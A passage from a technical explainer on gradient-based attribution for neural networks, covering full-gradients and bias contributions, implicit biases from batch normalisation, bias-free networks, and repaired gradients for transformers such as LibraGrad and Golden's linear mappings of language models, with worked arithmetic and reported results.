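The small network has two inputs and three biases (0, 0 and −1), so its full-gradients are five numbers. At (2, 0.9) all three neurons are on, so the derivatives with respect to the biases equal the output weights, 1, 3 and 2. Multiplying these by the biases gives 0, 0 and −2.

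| Input | Input-gradient | Bias-gradients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.9) | (3, 1) | (0, 0, −2) | 6 + 0.9 − 2 = 4.9 |
| (4, 1.8) | (3, 1) | (0, 0, −2) | 12 + 1.8 − 2 = 11.8 |
| (1.8, 0.9) | (1, 3) | (0, 0, 0) | 1.8 + 2.7 = 4.5 |

The first two inputs lie in the same linear region and have the same full-gradients, and the total equals the network's output at each. The full-gradients are therefore constant within a region and still let us recover the output, a combination no reasonable saliency map can achieve. They also differ between the two networks that have identical gradients at (2, 0.9). When the third bias is −0.5 instead of −1, its bias-gradient is −1 and the total is 5.9.

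Within a region, the D numbers in w and the single number b are enough to recover the output, because the F bias-gradients sum to b. Keeping the bias-gradients separate also shows where in the network each part of b arises. The reviewer who raised the earlier work doubted that this was useful in itself, arguing that a list of every neuron's activation would also account for the output but would not explain much.

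There are other exact ways to split up the output. Grabska-Barwińska points out that the same argument works from any layer onwards. If each activation in that layer is multiplied by the derivative of the output with respect to it, the products and the bias-gradients of all later layers sum to the output. In the small network at (2, 0.9), the three hidden neurons output 2, 0.9 and 0.1. Multiplying by the output weights gives contributions of 2, 2.7 and 0.2, which sum to 4.9 without any biases. Grabska-Barwińska also gives the example of a gazelle photograph that VGG-16 scores 23.7 for "gazelle". The contributions of the layer 6 activations and the biases in layers 7 to 16 sum to 23.7, and so do those of the pixels and the biases in all 16 layers. A completeness error of zero therefore confirms the arithmetic, but it doesn't show which decomposition is the right one.

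### When a bias gets all the credit

For the saturating function a − relu(b − x) with a = b = 1, the full-gradients at x = 2 attribute the whole output to the bias a. The neuron's input is −1, so it is off and neither x nor b affects the output. The contributions of x, a and b add up to 0·2 + 1 + 0 = 1.

At x = 0.5 the neuron is on. The input contributes 0.5, a contributes 1 and b contributes −1, for a total of 0.5. As x approaches 1 from below, the input's contribution rises towards 1, then drops to zero just past x = 1. The contribution of b jumps from −1 to zero at the same point, so the output doesn't jump.

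Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, object to jumps of this kind. Their example is relu(x − 10), a single neuron with a bias of −10. Just above the threshold, at x = 10 + ε, the output is only ε, but the input gets a score of 10 + ε and the bias gets −10. Just below it, both scores are zero. They regard the scores as an artefact. Their method, DeepLIFT, gives the input a score of ε when the baseline is zero and never assigns anything to a bias. The reviewer who cited this example found the jumps unintuitive and was not convinced that weak dependence is desirable.

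The jump correctly reflects which linear formula applies at x, because the formula changes at the threshold. But it is also a reason not to read individual bias-gradients as quantities of evidence. In a large network, a tiny change to the image can switch on a neuron that adds a large positive number and a large negative number that almost cancel.

### Constants that are not bias parameters

The equation holds only if the second sum includes every constant that the network adds, and many of these constants are not stored as bias parameters. Srinivas and Fleuret call those implicit biases, and in the networks they examined, the implicit biases were often much larger than the bias parameters.

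The most common source is batch normalisation, which many image networks apply after each convolution. It subtracts a mean from the neuron's value, divides by a standard deviation, multiplies by a trained number γ and adds a trained number β. During training, the mean and variance come from the current batch of images. When the network is in use they are fixed, so the whole operation amounts to multiplying by one constant and adding another. Grabska-Barwińska gives the added constant as

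β − γ · mean / √(variance + ε)

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Software typically stores only β under the name "bias", so a program that collects every parameter with that name misses the rest of the expression.

Suppose a neuron's weighted inputs sum to 7 and its own bias is 3, so batch normalisation receives 10. With a mean of 4, a standard deviation of 2, γ = 1 and β = 0.5, the output is (10 − 4)/2 + 0.5 = 3.5. The weighted inputs contribute 7/2 = 3.5, the neuron's own bias contributes 3/2 = 1.5, and the effective bias of the normalisation is 0.5 − 4/2 = −1.5. These sum to 3.5, which matches the output. Leaving out the mean's contribution of −4/2 = −2 would give 3.5 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 5.5, a completeness error of 2.

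In real networks, leaving out the biases can cause an error larger than the output. ResNet-50 is an image network with 50 layers and batch normalisation throughout, and its score for the correct class was 18.3 on the photograph of the gazelle. Grabska-Barwińska multiplied the activations in each layer by their derivatives and added up the products, without the biases. The totals differed greatly from 18.3, and for many layers they were negative.

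Preparing the image can also introduce a constant, because most image networks expect pixel values with the training set's average subtracted. If x is the original pixels, the subtraction is part of f and acts as a bias before the first layer. If x is the prepared pixels, the subtraction isn't part of f, and a value of zero means an average pixel instead of a black one. Either choice gives a correct total, as long as the user multiplies the gradient by the same x that f takes as input.

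Smooth activation functions create implicit biases of another kind. ReLU has none because relu(z) always equals its slope at z multiplied by z. For a smooth function σ, Srinivas and Fleuret draw the tangent at the current value z and write

σ(z) = σ′(z)·z + b_σ

where σ′(z) is the slope and b_σ is whatever remains. The softplus function log(1 + e^z), for example, is a rounded version of ReLU. At z = 1 it has a value of 1.313 and a slope of 0.731, so b_σ is 0.582. At z = 2 the value is 2.127 and the slope 0.881, so b_σ is 0.365. Multiplying each b_σ by the derivative of the output with respect to that neuron's activation, and adding the results to the other terms, restores the correct total.

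This extension is weaker than the result for ReLU networks. A network with smooth activations has no linear regions, and b_σ changes whenever the input does, so the full-gradients are not constant anywhere. Completeness also holds by definition, because Srinivas and Fleuret count anything that the input-gradient leaves out as an implicit bias, whereas in a ReLU network the remainder comes from constants that are known before the input is. In transformers, which multiply activations by one another, the sum over the bias parameters fails too.

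The completeness error is a good check for forgotten constants, but one test input is not enough, because leaving out a constant added to a neuron causes no error when that neuron is off. Testing inputs from different classes can turn on more neurons. The size of the error can also help to find its source. A missing bias in the output layer produces the same error for every input, while a missing constant in an earlier layer produces an error that changes from region to region.

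### How much of the prediction depends on the biases

A completeness error matters little if it is the same for every class score, since the ranking of the classes doesn't change. To test whether the constant b affects the ranking, Wang and colleagues computed w·x and b separately for every class on three standard sets of small images: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (photographs from 10 and 100 classes) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). They then classified each image by the highest w·x alone, or by the highest b alone.

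| Test accuracy | Full score | Only w·x | Only b |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 71.5% | 62.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.8% | 40.3% | 36.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.7% | 76.1% | 24.6% |

The constant b can classify images better than guessing, which would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 1% of the time on CIFAR-100. It can do this because it is constant only within a linear region. The image determines which neurons are on, and these determine which biases reach each class score. On CIFAR-100, the constants alone did almost as well as the part of the score that a gradient map describes. Neither part came close to the accuracy of the two together, so a user who looks only at w misses information that often decides the label.

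### Parameter changes that the input-gradient misses

Srinivas and Fleuret argue that an explanation should change whenever a change in the network's parameters alters the function. They show that input-gradients fail this requirement with a network that has one input and one hidden neuron:

f(x) = w1·relu(w0·x + b0) + b1

While the neuron is on, the derivative with respect to x is w1·w0, which contains neither bias. A small change to b0 doesn't affect it, and neither does a change of any size to b1. In a classifier, b1 might be the last bias in the score for "dog". Raising it by 5 could make the network label every photograph a dog without changing the input-gradient for "dog" on any of them. Guided backpropagation has the same defect.

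The full-gradients include b1, since the derivative of f with respect to b1 is always 1. While the neuron is on, they also include w1·b0. Srinivas and Fleuret state more generally that, for any parameter θ, the derivative of the full-gradients with respect to θ is zero if and only if the derivative of f with respect to θ is zero.

Half of this follows from completeness. The output is a fixed function of the full-gradients and the input values, so any small change to θ that alters the output at x must also alter the full-gradients at x.

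The other half is false, as f(x) = relu(w·x + 1) shows at x = 0. The output is 1 for every w, so its derivative with respect to w is zero, but the input-gradient equals w and changes with it. The same happens in an image classifier that represents black as 0. Changing a first-layer weight attached to a black pixel doesn't affect the output for that image, but it generally changes the gradient at that pixel. This is a minor fault, because the weight does affect the output for other images. But the full-gradients can also change when the predictions stay the same on every input.

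### One function, different full-gradients

For x ≥ 0, the networks relu(x) + 1 and relu(x + 3) − 2 compute the same function, x + 1, and both have an input-gradient of 1. In the first network, the bias inside the neuron is 0, and the only nonzero bias-gradient is 1. In the second, the bias-gradients are 3 and −2. At x = 5, the input term and the bias-gradients add up to 5 + 1 = 6 in the first network and 5 + 3 − 2 = 6 in the second. A user couldn't tell the networks apart from these predictions, but might conclude from the bias-gradients alone that the second relies on much larger internal evidence.

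Sundararajan and colleagues define implementation invariance as the requirement that two networks with identical outputs get identical attributions. The input-gradient and integrated gradients satisfy it because they use only the function's derivatives. Full-gradients do not satisfy it, so they meet the definition of weak dependence only loosely.

Such a difference can arise when engineers merge batch normalisation into the preceding convolution, which they often do to make a network faster. Another reviewer of Srinivas and Fleuret's paper asked whether the explanation stays the same after merging. In the batch normalisation example above, the neuron's own bias contributed 1.5 and the normalisation contributed −1.5. Merging replaces them with a single bias of 0, so the total stays the same but two sizeable bias-gradients disappear.

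Even the sign of an attribution can depend on how the network is written. Grabska-Barwińska notes that one ReLU neuron can compute the identity function, which returns its input, with either a positive or a negative weight if a bias keeps the neuron on. For inputs between −3 and 3, relu(x + 3) − 3 and 3 − relu(3 − x) both equal x. At x = 1, the hidden neuron contributes 4 in the first version, and the output bias of −3 brings the total to 1. In the second version, the neuron contributes −2 and the output bias adds 3. Grabska-Barwińska suggests that this is why the attributions computed from ResNet-50's hidden layers tend to change sign from one layer to the next, with large parts of the image turning from positive to negative.

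Restrictions on the input can also make input-gradients ambiguous. Networks that read DNA usually represent each position with four inputs, one for each letter, and set one of them to 1 and the others to 0. Suppose a neuron gives the four letters at a position the weights 5, 6, 5 and 4 and has no bias. Subtracting 5 from each weight and setting the bias to 5 produces the same result for every sequence, but the letter with weight 6 now contributes 1 instead of 6, and the bias contributes the other 5. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend subtracting the average weight in this way before computing attributions, so that a position doesn't look important just because all four of its weights are high. Strictly, the two versions are different functions, since they give different outputs when two letters are set to 1 at once. No real sequence produces such an input, but the derivatives depend on the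 function's values there.

### Adding the same function to every class score

Classifiers have a similar ambiguity, and it affects every map computed from a single class score. The softmax function turns the scores f_1, …, f_C of C classes into probabilities:

p_i = exp(f_i) / Σ exp(f_j)

Adding the same function g(x) to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because each exponential gains a factor of exp(g(x)), which cancels. But the gradient of every score changes by the gradient of g. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that g can be any function, so two classifiers with identical predictions can have completely different input-gradients.

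Suppose the small network computes the score for class A, and the score for class B is x1 + x2. At (2, 0.9) the scores are 4.9 and 2.9, and softmax gives class A a probability of 88%. Adding 10·x2 to both scores raises them to 13.9 and 11.9 but leaves the probability at 88%. The gradient of the class A score changes from (3, 1) to (3, 11), so x2 now appears far more important than x1. The completeness check still passes, because 3·2 + 11·0.9 − 2 = 13.9, which equals the new score.

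Using the difference between the two scores as the output number in step 1 removes the ambiguity. The difference has the gradient (2, 0) both before and after the addition, since g cancels, and its full-gradients still add up: 2·2 + 0·0.9 − 2 = 2. This map shows only what favours class A over class B. With many classes, the user can instead subtract the average of all the scores from one class's score. Shrikumar and colleagues proposed a form of this in 2016, noting that a neuron that contributes equally to every class has no effect on the probabilities and should get a score of zero.

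The training loss for a correct class i is −log p_i, and its gradient is also unaffected by g. But Srinivas and Fleuret warn against using it, because when the network is confident, the loss and its gradient are both close to zero, and small random effects of training can dominate. They also imagine adding a ripple, ε·sin(m·x), to the loss. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss never changes by more than 0.001, but its derivative can change by as much as 10. Two classifiers with nearly the same loss may therefore have very different gradients, although this example doesn't show that training produces such ripples.

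The gradients of ordinary classifiers often outline the object in the photograph, which is puzzling if gradients can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that the scores contain a model of what images of each class look like. One can read exp(f_i(x)), divided by a constant, as the joint probability density of image x and class i. The gradient of f_i is then the direction in which the image becomes more typical of the class. Softmax probabilities do not require this density to be realistic, but if it is, the gradient will pick out realistic features.

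To test this, they trained versions of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. One version had an extra training objective called score-matching, which fits the gradients of the implied density to those of the real data. It minimises the average of

trace(∇²f_i(x)) + ½·‖∇f_i(x)‖²

where the first term is the sum of the second derivatives of the score. Computing this term directly is expensive, so they estimated it from how much the score changes on average when they add a little noise to the image. A second version did the reverse and pushed the sum of second derivatives up, as far as a fixed limit. A third simply penalised large gradients.

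They then generated images by repeatedly changing random inputs to raise a class score. They used a separately trained classifier to check whether the resulting images belonged to the intended class.

| Training | Test accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score-matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Reversed score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.60% | 80.07% |

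The quality of the gradients followed the same pattern. Srinivas and Fleuret used each network's input-gradients to find the least important pixels, replaced these with the image's average colour, and measured how well the network still classified the images. The networks trained with score-matching or the gradient penalty did best, and the one with reversed score-matching did worst. Because some networks might tolerate damaged images better than others, Srinivas and Fleuret also used all four sets of gradients to choose pixels for the ordinary network. It classified the images better when the pixels were chosen with the gradients of the score-matching or gradient-penalty network than with its own. Experiments on CIFAR-10 had similar results.

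In that last comparison, a map computed from a different network did better, presumably because it better identified which parts of the photographs matter to any competent classifier. This makes it hard to treat success on such a test as proof that a map describes a particular network.

The evidence for the density explanation is mixed. The gradient penalty, which does not explicitly fit a density, produced more recognisable images than score-matching did, and Srinivas and Fleuret leave the reason open. The improvement may come from smoother gradients, whether or not the density is realistic. Score-matching also depended heavily on its settings. In 7 of the 20 combinations of settings they tried, its generated images were less recognisable than those of the ordinary network, though in two of these the classifier's accuracy had fallen below 35%. The ordinary network also gave noisy images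 higher scores than real ones, which is hard to reconcile with their conjecture that ordinary training already produces a fairly realistic density.

Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid explanations based on the gradients of single class scores, and they list their own full-gradient paper among the works that use these gradients. If such gradients are unavoidable, they recommend networks trained with score-matching or a gradient penalty. The advice goes further than the softmax argument requires, because adding g to every score leaves the differences between scores unchanged. The argument also doesn't apply to a network like CTEFNet, whose single output is the predicted El Niño index, because adding g to that output would change the forecast.

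## Networks without biases, and transformers

The completeness check works in a ReLU network because the network only multiplies by fixed weights, adds constants and switches neurons on or off. A network without biases has no bias-gradients, so the input-gradient and the input are enough to recover the output. In a transformer, the full-gradients generally don't add up to the output unless the user changes how the software computes them.

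### Networks without biases

Removing the bias from the third neuron of the small network gives

f(x1, x2) = relu(x1) + 3·relu(x2) + 2·relu(x1 − x2)

At (2, 0.9) the gradient is (3, 1) and the output is 3·2 + 1·0.9 = 6.9. Input×Gradient gives (6, 0.9), which also sums to 6.9. The gradient is (3, 1) for all positive inputs with x1 greater than x2, and we can still recover the output from the gradient and the input. This is the first of the two exceptions to Srinivas and Fleuret's impossibility result.

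The crease has moved from x1 − x2 = 1 to x1 = x2, a line through the origin. Scaling the input of a bias-free network scales every number inside it, so no neuron switches on or off. The straight line from zero to any input therefore stays inside one region. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, use this scaling property to prove that Input×Gradient equals integrated gradients with a zero baseline:

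1. Start from the scaling rule in the previous section, f(k·x) = k·f(x) for every positive k.
2. Differentiate both sides with respect to x_i. The left side gives k times the derivative at k·x, and the right side gives k times the derivative at x. The two derivatives are therefore equal.
3. Every point between zero and x has the form k·x, so the derivative is the same all along the path. Its average is the derivative at x.
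4. Integrated gradients multiplies this average by x_i − 0, which gives x_i · ∂f/∂x_i.

With its bias, the small network had integrated gradients of (2.36, 2.54) at the input (2, 0.9). Without the bias, they are (6, 0.9), the same as Input×Gradient, so a single backward pass computes them exactly.

The proof also covers functions with f(k·x) = k^p·f(x), where p is at least 1. Integrated gradients is then Input×Gradient divided by p. For example, f(x) = x² has p = 2. At x = 3 the derivative is 6, so Input×Gradient is 18 and integrated gradients is 9, which equals the output.

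To test how removing the biases affects a network, Hesse and colleagues trained three image networks on ImageNet, each with and without biases. They measured top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right class has one of the five highest scores. They also measured the average relative difference between Input×Gradient and a numerical estimate of integrated gradients.

| Network | Accuracy with biases | Accuracy without | Difference with biases | Difference without |
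|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG-16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 (a variant) | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The networks in the table, which were trained without biases, lose at most 1.44 percentage points of accuracy. Hesse and colleagues suspect that they learned to compensate by some kind of averaging within layers. Classifying by w·x alone was much less accurate in the experiment by Wang and colleagues because those networks had learned to use their biases.

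The saved computation matters most when training uses the attributions, because the software must then recompute them at every step. Hesse and colleagues trained a small network on medical survey data to predict whether a person would be alive ten years later, and rewarded it for relying on few features. Expected Gradients, a method that estimates integrated gradients by random sampling, needed about 32 samples per step to do as well as one gradient of the bias-free network, and did slightly better with more. On ResNet-50, using 32 samples made training take about 130 times as long.

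The rule f(k·x) = k·f(x) also limits what the network can compute. An input of all zeros gets a score of zero for every class. A bias-free network can compare two features, as relu(x1 − x2) does, but it can't compare a single feature with a fixed nonzero threshold, so it can't compute 1 − relu(1 − x).

For images, the same rule can be an advantage. Lowering the contrast, by multiplying the pixel values by a number below 1, sharply reduced the accuracy of the ordinary AlexNet but didn't affect that of the bias-free one. Only the ranking of the classes is invariant to contrast, although Hesse and colleagues describe the classifier's output that way. Suppose class A has the bias-free score above and class B has the score x1 + x2. At (2, 0.9) the scores are 6.9 and 2.9, and softmax gives class A a probability of 98%. Halving the inputs halves both scores, and the probability falls to 88%.

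A feature with the value zero still gets a score of zero, and Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that another baseline may suit some tasks better. The ambiguity from adding the same function to every class score also remains.

Bias-free networks have since been used outside image classification. Arcadia Science (2025) describes how the derivatives of a bias-free ReLU network exactly reproduce its output, and companion publications apply such linear maps to gene expression and to the link between genes and traits. Many language models with publicly available weights also omit the biases from their linear layers, but these models are transformers, and a transformer without biases still doesn't satisfy f(k·x) = k·f(x).

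### Why the sum fails in a transformer

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are pieces of text or square patches of an image, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Like the networks discussed so far, it applies fixed weights to these numbers. But it also multiplies and divides input-dependent numbers by one another, so the sum of each input times its gradient generally no longer equals the output.

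In *LibraGrad*, Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) call a function FullGrad-complete if its full-gradients add up to its output, as in the equation from the previous section. They show that functions that are linear plus a constant near the input have this property, and that adding two complete functions or applying one after the other gives another complete function. These results cover convolutions, ReLU, average pooling, batch normalisation with fixed statistics, and the skip connections that add a layer's input to its output.

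When two complete functions are multiplied, the attributions for their product sum to twice its output, because the derivative of a product has two terms, one for each factor, and each term accounts for the full output. For example, x² at x = 3, written as x·x, has an output of 9, but each factor contributes 3·3 = 9, so the attribution is 18.

When one function is divided by another, the Input×Gradient attributions sum to zero if they are complete for both functions. The numerator contributes the output to the sum, and the denominator contributes minus the output. For example, x1/x2 equals 3 at (6, 2). The derivatives there are 1/2 and −3/2, so Input×Gradient gives 3 to x1 and −3 to x2.

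Transformers divide in a step called LayerNorm, which rescales each token's numbers. Before applying any trained weights, it computes

LN(x)_i = (x_i − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the token's own numbers and ε is a tiny constant. For the list (1, 1, 3, 3), the mean is 2 and the variance is 1, so ignoring ε the result is (−1, −1, 1, 1). The derivatives of the fourth result are (0, 0, −1/2, 1/2). Multiplied by the inputs, they give (0, 0, −1.5, 1.5), which sums to 0 although the result is 1.

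This zero correctly describes the effect of small changes, but it poorly explains where the 1 came from. Doubling the list to (2, 2, 6, 6) also doubles the mean and the standard deviation, so LayerNorm returns the same result. Increasing every number by 1% likewise has no effect, which is why the Input×Gradient scores sum to zero.

Attention is a third source of error. For each token, an attention layer averages information across tokens, using weights that sum to 1. Both the weights and the information depend on the input, so the layer multiplies two functions of the input. If the attributions for each function summed to its output, the attributions for the product would sum to twice its output. The softmax that produces the weights doesn't have this property, so the error isn't an exact doubling.

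Many transformers also replace ReLU with a smooth gated activation. One of these, SiLU, multiplies its input x by a gate between 0 and 1, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). At x = 1 the output is 0.731, but the derivative times the input is 0.928.

Sarpong and Commey write that FullGrad satisfies completeness exactly. This is true for ReLU networks, but not for a standard transformer.

### Repairing the gradient

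The tangent method described earlier for smooth activations could restore the sum here too, because it counts whatever the derivative misses as an implicit bias. For x² at x = 3, the input would get 18 and the implicit bias −9. For LayerNorm, the inputs would get a total of 0 and the implicit bias would get the whole output, which would do little to show which tokens mattered.

Mehri and colleagues change the derivative instead. During the backward pass, the software treats some quantities as constants even though they depend on the input. The forward pass, and therefore the prediction, stays the same. Their method, LibraGrad, has four rules:

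- In attention, hold the attention weights constant, so that gradients pass only through the information being averaged.
- In gated activations such as SiLU, hold the gate constant.
- In LayerNorm, hold the denominator constant.
- Where the network multiplies two parallel branches, as in a layer type called SwiGLU, halve the gradient of each branch.

With the denominator held at 1, the derivatives of the fourth LayerNorm result become (−1/4, −1/4, −1/4, 3/4). Multiplying them by the inputs gives (−0.25, −0.25, −0.75, 2.25), which sum to 1.

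| Function | Output | Sum with ordinary derivatives | Sum after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² at x = 3, as a product of two branches | 9 | 18 | 9 |
| Fourth result of LayerNorm for (1, 1, 3, 3) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| SiLU at x = 1 | 0.731 | 0.928 | 0.731 |

More than one repair works. Mehri and colleagues prove that when both branches of a product are complete, the scores have the correct sum if one branch's gradient is multiplied by a and the other's by b, for any a and b that add up to 1. For example, x1·x2 equals 6 at (2, 3). Halving both gradients gives each input a score of 3, while holding x1 constant gives x1 a score of 0 and x2 a score of 6. Both pairs sum to 6, so a user can't choose between the repairs by checking completeness.

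Holding attention weights constant has a similar effect. Suppose an attention layer gives one token a weight of 0.9 and another a weight of 0.1, and their values are 2 and 5. The output is 1.8 + 0.5 = 2.3, and the repaired gradient assigns 1.8 to the first token and 0.5 to the second. If a third token caused the first token's weight to be high, it gets no credit for that influence in that layer.

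### What the repair improves

Mehri and colleagues measured the completeness error on 100 ImageNet images for each of seven vision transformers. FullGrad's average error was 11.0 before the repair and 0.0 after it. Plain Input×Gradient had an average error of 8.3, so without the repair, adding the bias-gradients increased the error.

Integrated gradients had an average error of 6.2, although in theory its scores add up exactly. Mehri and colleagues trace this to LayerNorm, which gives almost the same result at every point k·x on the path from a zero baseline, except very close to zero, where nearly all of the change happens. They used 50 evenly spaced steps to approximate the integral, and they prove that for LayerNorm alone, the scores from any fixed number of such steps add up to a total that approaches zero as LayerNorm's small constant ε approaches zero. Checking that the scores add up,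 as is usually advised, would reveal this failure, but taking a few more steps wouldn't fix it.

They then tested whether the maps identify patches that matter to the prediction by removing patches in order of importance and recording how often the network still predicted its original class. The score is 100 minus the average of this percentage over all stages of removal, so higher is better.

| Method | Before repair | After repair |
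|---|---|---|
| Random order | 25.4 | not applicable |
| Input×Gradient | 30.7 | 45.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 32.1 | not applicable |
| GenAtt (combines gradients with attention weights) | 48.7 | 51.5 |
| FullGrad+ | 40.6 | 64.2 |

FullGrad+ comes from earlier work by the same group. It computes Input×Gradient at every layer, using that layer's inputs, and adds these maps to the bias-gradients. Even after the repair, it is not complete, because it counts the output more than once. In the original small network at (2, 0.9), the inputs contribute 6.9, the hidden neurons 4.9 and the biases −2, for a total of 9.8, which is twice the output. The score of 64.2 is therefore for FullGrad+, not for FullGrad, which had the error of 0.0. Repaired Input×Gradient, which is complete apart from the biases, scored only 45.1. The repaired gradients clearly help, but the results don't show that a map is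 good because its scores sum exactly to the output.

The repair improved the average scores but not every individual score, although the abstract describes the improvement as universal. On a set of medical X-rays, the repair lowered the score of Input×Gradient from 25.5 to 21.6. On BEiT2-L, one of the seven transformers, it lowered the score of TokenTM, another method that uses attention weights, from 39.6 to 38.3.

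To see which repairs matter most, Mehri and colleagues removed them one at a time on a single transformer, EVA2-S.

| Version of FullGrad+ on EVA2-S | Score | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| All repairs | 71.7 | |
| Without the bias-gradients | 71.5 | −0.3% |
| Without the gated activation repair | 71.6 | −0.3% |
| Without the SwiGLU repair | 67.0 | −6.6% |
| Without the attention repair | 65.2 | −9.1% |
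| Without the LayerNorm repair | 49.9 | −30.4% |
| Without the attention and LayerNorm repairs | 61.2 | −14.7% |
| No repairs | 48.0 | −33.0% |

Removing the LayerNorm repair alone did much more damage than removing both the LayerNorm and attention repairs. The repairs interact, so a partly repaired gradient can be almost as bad as an ordinary one, and the damage from removing one repair doesn't measure the importance of that operation by itself. This weakens Mehri and colleagues' conclusion that LayerNorm is the most important factor.

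### Do the biases matter?

The 0.3% loss from leaving out the bias-gradients seems to conflict with Srinivas and Fleuret's 2019 finding that implicit biases, especially those from batch normalisation, are often large. The difference in architecture explains part of the discrepancy. Batch normalisation adds two constants, one from its stored mean and the other the trained β. LayerNorm has a counterpart only to β, because the mean it subtracts is a weighted sum of its inputs, which the gradient already accounts for.

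FullGrad+ also makes the effect of leaving out biases hard to see. The inputs to a later layer already include what the biases in earlier layers added, so a method that includes a map from every layer loses little when it drops the bias-gradients.

The deletion test also measures only the order of the patches. A large bias contribution spread evenly over the image would change the total but not that order. Mehri and colleagues suggest that software can omit the biases without severe consequences, which is reasonable advice for ranking patches on a transformer like EVA2-S. Users still need the biases if they want the scores to add up to the network's output, and the experiment provides little evidence about convolutional networks with batch normalisation.

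### A linear map for a language model

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, applies the same idea to language models, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. The output here is not one score but the whole list of numbers from which the model predicts its next token. For each input token i, Golden computes a matrix J_i, which contains the derivative of every output number with respect to every number representing that token. The attention weights, gates and normalisation denominators are held constant. The output is then

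y = Σ J_i · x_i

where x_i is the list of numbers for token i. No bias term appears because the linear layers in these models have no biases.

The relative error of this sum was about 10⁻⁶ at the usual 32-bit precision and 10⁻³ at 16-bit precision. In a later version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, Golden repeated the calculation at 64-bit precision, and the error fell below 10⁻¹³. The error therefore comes from rounding rather than from the method. The same sum with ordinary derivatives was far from the output.

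The sum is exact only for the input at which Golden computed the matrices. Even slightly different inputs have very different matrices, because the attention weights, gates and denominators all change. Golden called the models locally linear in the first version of the paper and "pointwise" linear in the later one. The later term is more accurate because the method produces a new formula for every input, whereas a ReLU network has one formula for a whole region.

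Different weights can reproduce a network's output exactly at one point without describing how the network behaves nearby. In the small network at (2, 0.9), where the output is 4.9, the weights (2.45, 0) and (2, 1) both do this without a constant. For SwiGLU, Golden holds one branch constant, whereas LibraGrad, by Mehri and colleagues, halves the gradients of both branches. Both methods give an exact total, but they can divide it differently among the tokens.

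Golden offers other evidence that the matrices reflect something about the model's computation. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", a few directions account for most of each matrix, and those directions correspond to words such as "bridge", "Marin" and "most". In another experiment, Golden took a matrix from a middle layer as the model processed "The Golden Gate" and used it to alter how the model processed "Here is a painting of the". Qwen 3 8B then continued the sentence with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". Golden presents these as pilot results, with one example for each of three models, so they suggest that the matrices carry meaning but don't establish how reliably they do.

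### The cost of an exact total

A repaired gradient is not the derivative of the network function. For x² at x = 3, the true derivative is 6 and the repaired one is 3. Raising x to 3.1 raises the output by 0.61. The true derivative gives an estimate of 0.6 for this rise, and the repaired one gives 0.3. The LayerNorm repair has the same problem. Halving every number in the input (1, 1, 3, 3) leaves LayerNorm's fourth output at 1, but the repaired gradient implies a fall to 0.5.

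In a ReLU network, the same input-gradient describes how the output responds to small changes and, together with the bias-gradients, accounts for the output. In a transformer, the user has to choose between these two uses. The ordinary gradient describes the response to a small change, but the Input×Gradient scores won't add up to the output. If the user wants scores that add up, they have to use altered derivatives, treat the remainder as an implicit bias, or use a path method such as integrated gradients with enough steps.

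The repaired gradient can still predict the effect of a large change better than the true gradient. Changing x from 3 to 0 lowers x² by 9, which equals the repaired attribution, while Input×Gradient with the true derivative predicts a fall of 18. This may partly explain why LibraGrad does well when patches are removed entirely, though removing one patch from an image is a more complicated change than setting every input to zero.

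Golden argues that small changes matter less for language models, because real text uses only a fixed set of tokens and nobody needs to know what happens between them. This is a fair point about tiny changes to the numbers that represent a token. But people also ask what would happen if one word replaced another, and the frozen map can't reliably predict that either, because the new word would change the quantities Golden held constant.

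Two methods keep the ordinary derivatives and add them up along paths. *IG-Lens* (2026) converts the model's internal state after each layer into a probability for the chosen next token, and scores each layer by the change in that probability since the previous one. If the probability in a two-layer model is 10% at the baseline, 30% after the first layer and 70% after the second, the layers get 20 and 40 percentage points. The scores add up exactly to the total change, but they apply to layers, not input tokens. *LIG* (2026) applies integrated gradients inside each layer and rescales the scores so that their total stays the same from one module to the next. Combining the modules' attributions only approximately reproduces the attribution for the whole layer.

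Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, give up additive totals. Their method learns to rank a language model's internal components by importance. At each training step it keeps a random number of the highest-ranked components, largely replaces the others with their values from a different input, and adjusts the ranking so that the model still gives its original answer. On a benchmark for finding the components responsible for a behaviour, it significantly outperformed every other method they tested, including integrated gradients and two methods, AttnLRP and GIM, that modify the backward pass by hand. The benchmark measures how well a method picks the components to keep, which their method is trained to do, so the result doesn't show that its scores would make better maps of the input.

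## Turning the full-gradients into one picture

The full-gradients of an image network can contain millions of numbers for one photograph, too many to read as a list. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore propose the FullGrad map, a single picture made by processing the full-gradients and adding them up. Unlike the full-gradients, the FullGrad map does not account exactly for a ReLU network's output.

### Why convolutional networks can be drawn

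Because a convolutional network adds each filter's bias at every position, the filter's bias-gradients form a grid with the same layout as the image. Each bias-gradient belongs to a neuron that responds to the pixels around one position, so it makes sense to draw it there.

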